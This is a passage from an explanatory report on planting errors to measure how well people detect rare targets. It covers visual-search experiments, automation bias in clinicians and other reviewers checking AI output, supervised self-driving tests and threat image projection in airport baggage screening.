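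Feedback may matter more for rarely planted targets. Students without feedback became no better at finding the target that appeared in 20% of the probes, while students with feedback improved by 0.27 standard deviations. But the reported *p*-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. Feedback may help because students without it missed about 30% of the probes, and a target they never noticed could not change how common they thought targets were.

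The feedback group was also more accurate overall, at 75.1% compared with 68.0%. The researchers suggest that feedback improved motivation, but the groups may have differed in ability. Nobody got feedback in the block without probes, yet the gap was not reliably larger in the block with them.

### When the seeding stops

These experiments show that the same people detect more when a tester plants targets, so a score measured during seeding describes how well they perform with seeding. We can only infer that detection would fall if a hospital ended a long-running programme, because each student in the probe experiments searched fewer than 700 displays.

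Evidence about how long the effect lasts is mixed. Chen and Howe write that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials, which for the hospital reviewer is less than a day's work. CREST's *Detecting rare targets*, a guide from a British security research centre, reports that the long-term history of targets influences people more than recent trials do. Both could be true if a burst only briefly overrides an expectation built up over years. A year of steady seeding might then create a new expectation that fades slowly.

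The hospital could stop planting errors for a while and see whether the reviewer reports fewer natural ones, provided that the AI system's error rate stays the same. With one reviewer, this would take too long. If her detection rate fell from 60% to 49%, she would catch about eight natural errors a month instead of ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, the hospital would need more than three years with planted errors and as long without them. Ten similar reviewers could provide the same evidence in about five months with planted errors and five months without.

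### Classes that nobody plants

The second probe experiment suggests that planting targets of one class does little to help people find targets of other classes. Chen and Howe describe a 2007 experiment that found the same with objects instead of letters. A frequent tool helped people find a rarer tool, but a water bottle in 44% of displays did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

Whether seeds also reduce detection of other classes is less clear. In the eye-tracking experiment, students looked first at items resembling the frequently planted target, yet they also found more of the other target, which made up 20% of the probes. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (Chan and Chan, 2022) provides the most direct evidence of possible harm. Its participants monitored a display of changing colours or tilted shapes for several minutes. When all targets were of one kind, making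 them rare raised the miss rate by 7 to 8 percentage points. When participants watched for two kinds at once, their miss rate was 8 to 12 points higher for the rarer kind than for the common one. Chan and Chan infer that adding frequent targets of another kind does not remove the low-prevalence effect and may worsen it, but they had to compare experiments with different displays.

Chan and Chan also tested whether frequent targets make people more alert in general. Participants had to report occasional screen flashes while they searched, and did so equally well whether the main targets were frequent or rare. A reviewer who finds more wrong doses during a seeding programme may therefore be no more attentive to the rest of the summary.

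All of this is easier to establish with letters than with clinical notes, because Ts and Os share no visual features, whereas a real class of error can take many forms. The bursts of 2007 helped people find guns and knives that differed from the planted ones, so planted targets need not exactly match the real ones. The probe researchers suggest that planting varied weapons might make people look for weapons in general, but they did not test this.

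The hospital reviewer can recognise a wrong dose only by checking the notes, so seeded errors would have to change what she checks rather than where she looks first. She might start with the doses and skip the allergies if she is short of time, but letter-search experiments can't show whether she would. They also can't show how professionals respond to months of seeding when errors are much rarer than 10% and a poor score could affect their jobs.

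Being watched can change performance too. The probe paper cites a 2015 experiment by Miyazaki in which recording people on video improved their detection overall but did not reduce the low-prevalence effect. A seeding programme that staff know about may have a similar effect.

### Limiting the effect

Planting targets at a low rate keeps the test closer to ordinary work, as when Evans and colleagues spread their planted cancer cases over nine months. Adding clean cases could hold prevalence constant, but at a prevalence of 1.7%, each planted case would need about 58 clean ones. Planting twenty cases a month would then more than double the hospital reviewer's workload.

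Varying the classes prevents one kind of error from becoming much more common than the rest. In the second probe experiment, students improved on both targets when the probes were split evenly. With 62 classes, each would get so few seeds that any benefit might be too small to notice. That would suit a hospital that wants to measure unaided performance, but not one that wants to improve it.

Delaying feedback helps keep seeds hidden, but the fourth probe experiment suggests it won't remove their effect, because reviewers still notice most of them.

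### Seeding permanently

An organisation can also keep the effect by making seeding part of its safeguards. The detection rate then applies to reviewers' actual working conditions, as long as the rate and mix of seeds stay the same. In this case, the probe researchers recommend immediate feedback, particularly after a miss, so that reviewers see the target they overlooked.

Chen and Howe tested a version of this for breast screening. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe compared this arrangement with a single reader who spent the time saved on images with planted targets. Real targets appeared in 4% of images, and the planted ones raised the total to 44%. Chen and Howe told the readers, who were not radiologists, about the planted targets and their purpose.

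In both of Chen and Howe's experiments, the odds were about nine to one that readers found more of the real targets under the arrangement with planted ones. When the targets were blurred discs, hard to distinguish from the background, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. Each experiment had only seven pairs of readers, and the two arrangements used different rules for confirming a reported target. Chen and Howe also did not test readers working alone without planted targets, which would be the relevant comparison for a hospital where one person checks each summary.

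To raise prevalence to 44%, the hospital would have to add about 755 faulty summaries a month to the reviewer's 1,000 real ones. Reaching 10% would take about 92. The extra false alarms would also take time, since somebody has to deal with every good summary she returns.

Professionals may also object. *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?* reports a survey about using fictional patients to monitor radiologists as they work. Of the 153 who answered, 44% opposed the idea and 31% supported it. Only 10% of those invited replied, so the results may not represent radiologists as a whole. The most common concern was time away from clinical work, which 89% mentioned. Fear of disciplinary action was a concern for 67%, and 84% expected confusion when a radiologist tried to phone in an urgent finding about a fictional patient. Telling radiologists immediately that a case was fictional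 would avoid those calls, and 55% wanted immediate feedback.

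## Experiments that plant errors in AI and automated-driving systems

Unlike a baggage screener, who has only the X-ray image to go on, someone checking an AI system also sees the system's answer, which can sway them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite evidence against it. Researchers measure this bias by giving people wrong outputs and counting how often they accept them.

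### Replies that doctors sign

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study, 20 primary care physicians each handled 18 patient messages that came with a draft reply. Four of the drafts (22%) contained factual errors or harmful omissions. An error counted as caught only if the reply the physician sent no longer contained it.

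On average, the physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 missed each error, and only one physician addressed all four. Medical Economics reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, some physicians must have edited a draft and left the error in, so an edit is not reliable evidence of careful review.

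Four errors are too few to show which kinds are hardest to spot. If 13 of 20 people miss an error, the exact 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is 41% to 85%. The score also covers only the faulty drafts, so it leaves out false alarms.

In a survey, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use. Most had evidently not noticed that more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty.

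### Wrong suggestions on medical images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve (30%) of the next 40 were wrong.

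| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. Experience helped only when the suggestion was wrong, so a hospital that tested its staff with a system that made no errors could not have identified who could cope with a faulty one.

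Experience protected people more fully in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms in 20 scans, once with AI and once without. In half of the scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group had only three readers, so one unusually independent person could account for much of the difference.

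Both studies leave open whether a better display would help. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a 2026 experiment in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three rounds: alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a heatmap of the regions that influenced the advice. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists. The radiologists saw the advice before giving an opinion in half of the altered cases and after giving one in the other half.

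The radiologists followed 36% of the wrong recommendations they saw before answering. When they saw the advice after answering, they changed their answer towards the wrong recommendation in 34% of cases. With heatmaps, the two rates fell to 18% and 17%.

Heatmaps may have helped less than these figures suggest. The heatmap round came last, so some of the improvement could be practice. The effect is also smaller in the study's adjusted model, where the odds of following wrong advice with heatmaps were 0.56 times the odds without them. That would bring 36% down to about 24%. Asking for the radiologist's opinion first made little difference, though the researchers suggest an initial unaided reading as part of a safer workflow. They present the experiment as showing that such bias exists and can be reduced, not as an estimate of how often it happens in clinics.

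### Mistakes people would have made anyway

A person who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake without it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counted automation bias whenever a resident's answer matched the AI's wrong one, even if the resident would have chosen that answer without advice. Dratsch and colleagues' study also doesn't isolate the effect of wrong advice. It compared wrong suggestions with right ones, so the difference combines the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice.

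To isolate the harm, researchers need to know how the same people do on the same cases without AI. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpret 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. The researchers chose cases that included the system's own errors rather than planting any. It had missed 14 cancers and wrongly marked 14 normal mammograms, so its output was wrong for 47% of the set.

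Working alone, the readers detected a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI would miss, compared with 39% when they used the AI. They would have missed almost half of the other 61% even without the AI.

Readers correctly cleared 39% of the normal mammograms that the AI had falsely marked, up from 21% without it. If they had trusted the false marks, they should have cleared fewer. They may have taken a mark with a low suspicion score as reassurance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it when they worked alone, and only two did with the AI.

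Readers could also have become less willing to recall patients in general in the second round, which would lower both detection and false alarms. In signal detection terms, the change from 71% hits and 79% false alarms to 39% and 61% raises the criterion *c* by about 0.68 and lowers sensitivity, d′, by about 0.3. This calculation is rough because the figures are medians from cases selected for the AI's mistakes. Comparing the two rounds on cancers that the AI marked would help to separate a general reluctance to recall patients from misplaced trust in an unmarked image.

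Eye tracking showed that readers looked at slightly fewer places on the cancers that the AI had missed, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. The difference amounts to less than one place in a 25-second reading. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain a 32-point drop by itself, though an average doesn't show whether some readers never looked at the tumour. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, notes that the study used one company's system and that its readers were new to AI support.

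A randomised trial can also measure the effect of bad advice by giving it to only some participants. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. NEJM Clinician reports that 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions given to one group and gave the other group error-free suggestions. The group given errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, despite their training.

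About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. The rest could not have been misled by it, so including their scores reduces the average difference between the groups. If bad advice affected only the physicians who read it, its effect on them was about 1.4 times the average effect. The trial does not measure how physicians would have done without AI, because the comparison group had good advice.

Language models could be more misleading than older software because their output is fluent and sounds confident. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

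A hospital that wants to know how many AI errors its reviewers catch needs to measure their detection rate with the AI present, regardless of why they miss the rest. To decide whether reviewers should see the AI's answer before forming their own, it also needs their detection rate without the AI.

### Scoring teaching videos

In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience, recruited from Taiwanese universities, scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria before seeing an AI system's scores. In a second round, they saw the AI's score and reasoning for each of the 120 ratings, recorded how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores.

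The researchers altered 34 of the 120 AI scores (28%), each by at least two points. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong and told them to verify its scores, but did not mention the alterations. They excluded eight of the 34 altered scores from the analysis because the right score was unclear or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video.

An expert counted as catching an error if they rated their agreement with the AI's score 1 or 2 out of 5. The experts caught 44% of the remaining 26 errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's good scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones. They caught more of the errors when the AI's score was too generous (51%) than when it was too harsh (40%).

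These rates give a d′ of 1.13 and a *c* of 0.72, so the experts had a modest ability to tell bad scores from good ones and were reluctant to object. The agreement ratings give a similar d′ of about 1.05, based on a randomly chosen altered score getting less agreement than a randomly chosen good one 77% of the time. With the same ability and a neutral cut-off, the experts would have caught about 71% of the errors and objected to about 29% of the good scores.

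The experts revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI score was a planted error and in 17% of cases where it was good. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise bad output without changing their own scores. But someone who has already given a sensible score should keep it after seeing a bad one from the AI. The experiment never asked anyone to correct the AI's score, so the low revision rate is little evidence of whether they would have done so.

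The altered scores rarely misled the experts. Experts revised about 66 ratings after seeing an altered score, and 17% of those revisions moved towards the error. That is about 11 of 312 ratings, or less than 4%, whereas Pesapane's radiologists accepted the wrong suggestion in 34% of cases even after forming their own opinion. The size of the errors may partly explain the difference, because a suggestion one category away from your own is easier to accept as a fair difference of opinion than one that is two to four points away.

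A single researcher settled the correct scores after seeing the AI's comments, which makes the ground truth weaker. This barely affects the catch rate, because the planted errors were large, but the choice of which errors to keep does affect it. One video placed the copying of DNA in the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge it. The AI detected the mistake. The researchers excluded planted errors that needed outside knowledge, which are the kind these experts were least able to catch.

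### Answers from AI agents

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to reach an answer, and a reviewer has to decide how many to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a system whose agent browses the web for a user and displays a record of what it did. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The researchers used errors the agent had made itself rather than inserting their own.

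In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once, one of which was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent did not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

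The second study tested three ways of summarising an agent's work. Participants judged nine finished answers, six of them wrong. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that cited evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process had looked reasonable, and a flowchart displays the process without showing whether the agent carried out each step properly. However, each design came with different tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder. The gap between the flowchart and the list was six answers out of 23.

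For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and compared it with the ordinary display. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half of them wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one. The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct answers, since participants rejected two of these with the ordinary display and none with the new one.

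With the new display, participants who found an error took an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But those who missed one were more confident, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The display may have encouraged this, because it showed a green check mark next to any requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met. The evidence for the change in confidence is weak, since the 95% interval for the effect runs from almost nothing to very large.

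The test was also too small to rule out a useful improvement in detection. Finding a rise from 54% to 75% with 80% power would take about 78 wrong answers per display, and the test had 24.

### One surprise per driver

Some cars steer and brake by themselves but need a driver to step in when the system fails. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested on a track whether drivers would step in. Drivers supervised a car that drove itself without a fault for about 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed an obstacle that the automation would not avoid, either a stationary car or a garbage bag.

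Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it, so a camera that checks where a driver is looking would not have detected the problem. The researchers had explained the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the obstacle but didn't understand that they had to act, because they expected the car to deal with it.

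A later analysis of 76 drivers in this test, *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), found that those who crashed were slower at every stage, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not change how they responded. Every driver who crashed reported high trust that the car would avoid the obstacle, but they reported this afterwards, and the crash could easily have influenced what they remembered.

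A driver can't usefully take this test twice. It measures how someone reacts to an unexpected failure after the car has driven faultlessly for a long time. After the first obstacle, the driver knows that the automation can fail and that the researchers stage hazards, so a second obstacle would measure how well a forewarned driver watches the road. More faultless driving might restore some trust in the car, but the driver would still know what kind of experiment it was.

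With one result per driver, a tester can estimate how a group performs but can't score individual drivers. Even the estimate of the group's crash rate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 39%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new warning halves the crash rate from 28% to 14%, researchers would need about 130 drivers with the warning and 130 without, and each would have to spend half an hour on a track before anything happens.

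Researchers can use the uneventful half hour to count false alarms, in which a driver brakes or takes the wheel for no reason.

Experiments with AI output have the same problem in a milder form. A doctor who spots one absurd draft will probably read the next more carefully, and is then no longer an unsuspecting reviewer. A tester can check for this by randomising the order of the errors and comparing how often people catch the first error they see with how often they catch later ones. With 20 doctors, that leaves 20 results from unsuspecting reviewers, however many errors each doctor sees.

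### How the designs affect the detection rate

The table gives the share of wrong outputs that people caught or resisted.

| Study | People tested | Share of outputs that were wrong | What counted as a catch | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 physicians | 22% | Sent reply no longer has the error | 33% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 30% | Correct grade | 20% to 46%, rising with experience |
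| Pesapane and colleagues, advice first | 6 radiologists | 30% | Did not follow the altered advice | 64%, or 82% with heatmaps |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 screening readers | 47% | Detected a cancer the AI missed | 39% |
| Dong and colleagues | 12 experts | 28% | Low agreement with the AI's score | 44% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 technology workers | 50% | Judged the answer wrong | 54% |
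| Victor and colleagues | 76 drivers | One event in about 30 minutes | Avoided the obstacle | 72% |

The drivers faced the rarest failure and had the highest success rate of any group without heatmaps, but an object in the road is much easier to see than a faulty sentence in a letter. The tasks differ too much to tell from these figures which profession oversees AI best. It would be more useful to know whether each group did better or worse than it would in its ordinary work.

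In every study except the driving test, at least a fifth of the outputs were wrong. A dependable system might be wrong in 2% of cases, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose that the video experts reacted to rarity as people do in the visual search experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled, and that the experts' criteria had a standard deviation of 0.4. If the share of wrong scores fell from 28% to 2%, the experts' *c* would rise from 0.72 to about 1.28 and their detection rate would drop from 44% to about 24%.

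That adjustment may be too large for people who don't notice how common the errors are. Biro's physicians missed most of the faulty drafts and still called them trustworthy, so the high error rate can't have made them much more vigilant. The error rate would matter more for Grunde-McLaughlin's participants, who could redo a task in the browser and find out that the agent was often wrong.

Knowing that they are in a study can lead participants to catch more errors or fewer. They expect someone to examine their answers and usually have no other work waiting, so they probably check more carefully than usual. Several people who reviewed the agent's answers wanted a quicker way to check them because they would not make that much effort in everyday life. But participants may also be less careful because no patient is at risk if they miss something, and drivers on a test track may assume that the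 researchers would not let them get hurt. For office work such as checking text, the extra care seems likely to have the larger effect, so the measured detection rates would be too high. For the driving test, it is hard to guess whether the rates would be too high or too low.

Trust also depends on what happens before the first error. Dratsch's radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions in a row, which probably made them more willing to accept the wrong ones and so lowered their scores compared with a test that has errors from the start. Someone who has used a dependable system for a year has seen far more correct suggestions, so the scores may still overstate how well that person would catch errors. But long use can also teach people a system's weak points, and they can't learn those from 40 mammograms or half an hour on a track.

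The choice of errors affects the detection rate more predictably. Dong and colleagues kept only large errors that an expert could verify from the video, which raises the rate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues preferred tasks that nobody could check from a single screenshot, which lowers it. Taib and colleagues selected cancers that a commercial AI system had missed, some of which were probably hard for anyone to see.

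Detection rates also depend on what counts as catching an error. Biro's physicians had to fix an error to get credit for it, so those who had doubts but sent the draft anyway were counted as missing it. Dong's experts only had to express disagreement, without saying what was wrong. They could also compare the AI's scores with their own earlier ones. A reviewer who approves finished AI output usually has no answer of their own to compare, so 44% is probably too high an estimate for that job.

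## Planted threat images in airport baggage screening

Many countries require airports to plant images of threats during live baggage screening. Threat image projection software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. This gives the officers who inspect the bags (screeners) something to find, and the software records how often they find it. Because it runs all day, it produces far more data than laboratory experiments do. Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years.

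### From the image library to the score

An airport can also test screeners by sending people through the checkpoint with weapons. *Threat image projection system*, a US patent filed in 1998, proposes software instead because screeners come to recognise testers and pay more attention when they see them, and hiring many testers is expensive.

The software draws on a library of threat images. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, each of the two types of X-ray machine had its own library of about 1,000 images. Around 600 showed home-made bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other prohibited items. Every object appeared from four angles, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. In Britain the government approves the libraries. The Department for Transport's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* lists those that airports may install, and the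 department extended the list to libraries for hold baggage in April 2026.

The software then picks bags at random, usually 1% to 4% of them. The European airport aimed for 2.9%. In the patent's design, the software checks that the chosen item fits the bag, because a large weapon in a small purse would reveal the test. If the item doesn't fit, the software cancels the insertion and notifies the screener, who may have glimpsed part of the image.

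A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and immediately sees whether it was planted. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the planted item, since the bag could also contain a real weapon. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. A screener who doesn't press the button in time (the patent suggests six seconds) gets a message about the missed image. The machine stores each hit or miss under the screener's login, and the airport calculates a hit rate for the month or half-year.

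Researchers also use these scores. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports a four-month field study in which screeners worked for up to an hour at a time, instead of the 20 minutes EU rules normally allow. Their hit rate fell during a session only when they had many images to inspect per minute.

### Planted items and complete stored bags

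At a passenger checkpoint, the software has to insert the threat image into the X-ray image of the bag on the belt, because the screener can see the bag and its owner. Screeners of hold baggage often can't see either, so the software can show them a stored image of a complete bag that never passed through the machine.

With complete images, staff can inspect each one beforehand and discard any that look wrong or are too easy. They can also include images of harmless bags as clean cases to measure how often a screener raises a false alarm.

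Insertion into real bags doesn't allow this. When a screener rejects a bag without a planted item, the machine records an alarm, even if the bag contains a real knife. Many other rejections are for bottles of liquid over the size limit or laptops that the passenger forgot to take out. The airport therefore knows the hit rate but not the false-alarm rate, and cannot calculate sensitivity. (Where both rates are available, Buser recommends dₐ, a variant of d′ that allows the evidence to vary more for dangerous bags than for harmless ones.)

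Some airports now have screeners inspect cabin baggage from a separate room. That removes the main obstacle to using complete stored images for cabin baggage as well.

### How reliable the scores are

In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) compared the two methods and tested whether screeners who scored well on some days also scored well on others.

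| | Cabin baggage | Hold baggage |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 333 | 74 |
| What the software showed | Item inserted into a real bag | Complete stored bag, half of them harmless |
| Frequency | 1 in 50 bags | 1 in 30 bags |
| Correlation between odd and even days | 0.19 over one month, 0.33 over seven | 0.70 over one month, above 0.9 over six or more |
| Correlation between successive periods | 0.32 to 0.58 | 0.60 to 0.75 |

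The researchers concluded that the scores were reliable enough to judge individuals in hold baggage but not in cabin baggage. One reason was that cabin screeners already detected nearly all of the planted items, so their scores hardly differed. Another was that the difficulty of a cabin image depended on luck, since the software might put the same gun in an almost empty bag for one screener and behind a tangle of cables for another. In the hold study, each of 64 bombs appeared in the same eight bags, which experts had chosen to range from easy to hard.

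The correlations understate reliability because each half of the data contained only half of the images. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this, raising the seven-month cabin figure from 0.33 to 0.50, the highest cabin figure from 0.58 to 0.73, and the one-month figure for hold baggage from 0.70 to 0.82. Cabin scores were still less reliable than hold baggage scores, but the best of them were reliable enough to compare groups.

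Buser and colleagues later showed that cabin scores can be reliable if each screener sees enough planted images. On average, a reliability of 0.7 required 125 images, 0.8 required 214 and 0.9 required 481. Screeners saw about 345 every six months, so a typical screener's six-month score was reliable enough to justify retraining but below the ideal of 0.9. At the airport's planting rate, a screener would have to check about 7,400 bags to see 214 planted images.

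### Why reliability fell as scores rose

Reliability for a given number of images declined steadily over the period those averages cover. In the first half-year, 93 images were enough for a reliability of 0.7, but by the eighth it took 189. The number needed for 0.9 rose from 357 to 728, more than any screener saw in that half-year. Some screeners also saw fewer images, because they worked part time in other areas or on machines outside the study. By the end, 82% of them had seen too few for a reliability of 0.8.

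The cause was probably a ceiling effect. As the average hit rate rose over the four years, screeners bunched near the top, and the true differences between them shrank faster than chance variation did.

Suppose screeners detect 80% of planted images on average, and their true detection rates have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. With 100 images each, chance adds a standard error of 4 points, and reliability is 36 ÷ (36 + 16) = 0.69. If the average rises to 95% and the standard deviation of the true rates falls to 2 points, the standard error falls to 2.2 points, so each score is more precise. But the ranking of screeners is less trustworthy, because reliability drops to 0.46.

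Buser and colleagues recommend that airports replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. This restores the differences between screeners' scores, but it also lowers the average even if no screener has gotten worse. An airport that wants to track performance from year to year would have to keep some images unchanged and score those separately.

The hit rate may have risen because screeners became better at finding weapons, through experience, training or stricter selection, or because they became familiar with the library. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. Given the size of the libraries, a screener who saw 345 images every half-year, drawn evenly from the two, would have seen any one image only once or twice in four years, but the same object five or six times, from one angle or another. So screeners are unlikely to have memorised many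 images, but they could have learned what the library's bombs look like, which would help them find real bombs only if those look similar.

### Images that look planted

Because the software places items automatically, some of the images look unrealistic. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate the realism of 600 planted images from their own airport, with at least 12 screeners rating each image.

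Screeners judged 24% of the images to contain an artefact, a visible flaw left by the insertion. In some, the item seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and in others it lay at an odd angle to everything around it, such as a bomb tilted at 45 degrees above a flat laptop. They also judged 26% of the images to show an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. Altogether, 34% had at least one of these problems.

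Most of the problems occurred in images of trays. When the software placed an item in a tray of loose things such as shoes, keys and jackets, 65% of the images had an artefact or an unrealistic scenario, compared with 8% when it placed the item in a bag. The ratings are limited because screeners could report only flaws they noticed. Screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, so they may not know exactly what one looks like on the screen.

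If screeners find planted items by their flaws, the hit rate partly measures how well they recognise a test. They might also start looking for flaws instead of weapons. The same researchers tested how much this matters in a second study. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 other screeners search the 600 images, mixed with three times as many threat-free images.

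Items at an odd angle were easier to find, but items that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers suggest that an odd angle attracts the eye immediately, but people notice that one object passes through another only after they have picked out both. The overall effect was small. The airport's screeners missed 11.7% of planted items, and the researchers estimate that they would have missed 12.8% if none had been misaligned.

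Simple bags and trays distorted the scores much more. When the researchers left out images of them, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. An attacker would presumably hide a weapon in a cluttered bag, so an airport's hit rate probably overstates how often its screeners would find a real one. The researchers compared existing images rather than changing one feature at a time, so these estimates depend on their assumptions about what causes what.

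Airports could plant more items in cluttered bags, but the researchers advise still planting some in trays, because screeners might otherwise stop searching trays carefully. Newer scanners could also reduce artefacts, because they show a bag from several angles or in three dimensions, which helps software find a position and orientation in which the planted item looks natural. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (Wang, Megherbi and Breckon, 2020) describes software that first identifies the separate objects in the bag and then searches for a plausible place for the planted item.

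### Rewards and penalties

*Threat Image Projection*, a page the US Transportation Security Administration published by 2009, states that the agency used results from the planted images to evaluate individual officers and plan their training. In the EU and the United States, screeners who score below a set standard must take extra training. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

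Short scoring periods make this risky. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a standard that applies to monthly performance. A screener who sees 345 planted images in half a year sees about 58 in a month, which at the European airport would give a reliability of only about 0.5. Suppose the pass mark is 80% and a screener detects 85% of planted images in the long run. This screener has about a 15% chance of failing in any month and an 86% chance of failing at least once in a year. With a half-yearly score based on 345 images, the chance of failing is below 1%.

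The results also depend on the settings. According to the manufacturer Rapiscan, a supervisor can change how often images appear, how long screeners have to respond, which kinds of threat they see and which image library the machine uses. A manager who is judged on the scores could raise them by changing these settings, without improving detection. Low scores are also hard to interpret. Fox News (2015) reported that 501 of the 830 security officers at Orlando International Airport failed the test in a single month. Without knowing the pass mark and how difficult the images were, we can't tell whether the officers were poor at their job or the test was unusually hard.

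Rewarding hits alone gives screeners a reason to reject bags at the slightest doubt. In Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin study, individual screeners rejected between 0% and 19% of the bags without a planted item. Two screeners with the same hit rate could therefore differ greatly in skill. An airport may want cautious screeners, but it should then find out how many unnecessary searches their caution causes.

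In *Airport security contradictions*, an ethnographic study of an Italian airport, Bassetti (2017) describes the unplanned side effects of a change to threat image projection and argues that such effects can increase workers' resistance.

### When "not planted" sounds like "safe"

Immediate feedback creates a further problem, because screeners learn whether a suspicious object was planted. If one bag in 100,000 contained a real bomb or gun, a screener at the European airport would see 2,900 planted items for every real one. When the screener pressed the button and learned that nothing was planted, the suspicious object would nearly always be harmless.

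Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may therefore come to treat the message as confirmation that the bag is safe, when it actually means that the suspicious object is really in the bag. Staff must then search the bag, which provides some protection, but a screener who expects to find nothing may pass on the suspicion half-heartedly, or a colleague may search carelessly. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests with real objects, so that screeners experience threats that the software did not plant.

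Delaying the feedback would avoid the problem but would be impractical at a checkpoint, because staff would have to search a bag for a gun that isn't there while the passenger waits.

### What makes airports suitable for seeding

According to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, screeners decide within seconds whether a bag might contain a prohibited item. They can therefore see hundreds of planted images in a few months without much extra work. A typical screener sees 214 in less than four months, while the hospital reviewer, with 1,000 summaries and 20 seeds a month, would need almost 11 months to see that many.

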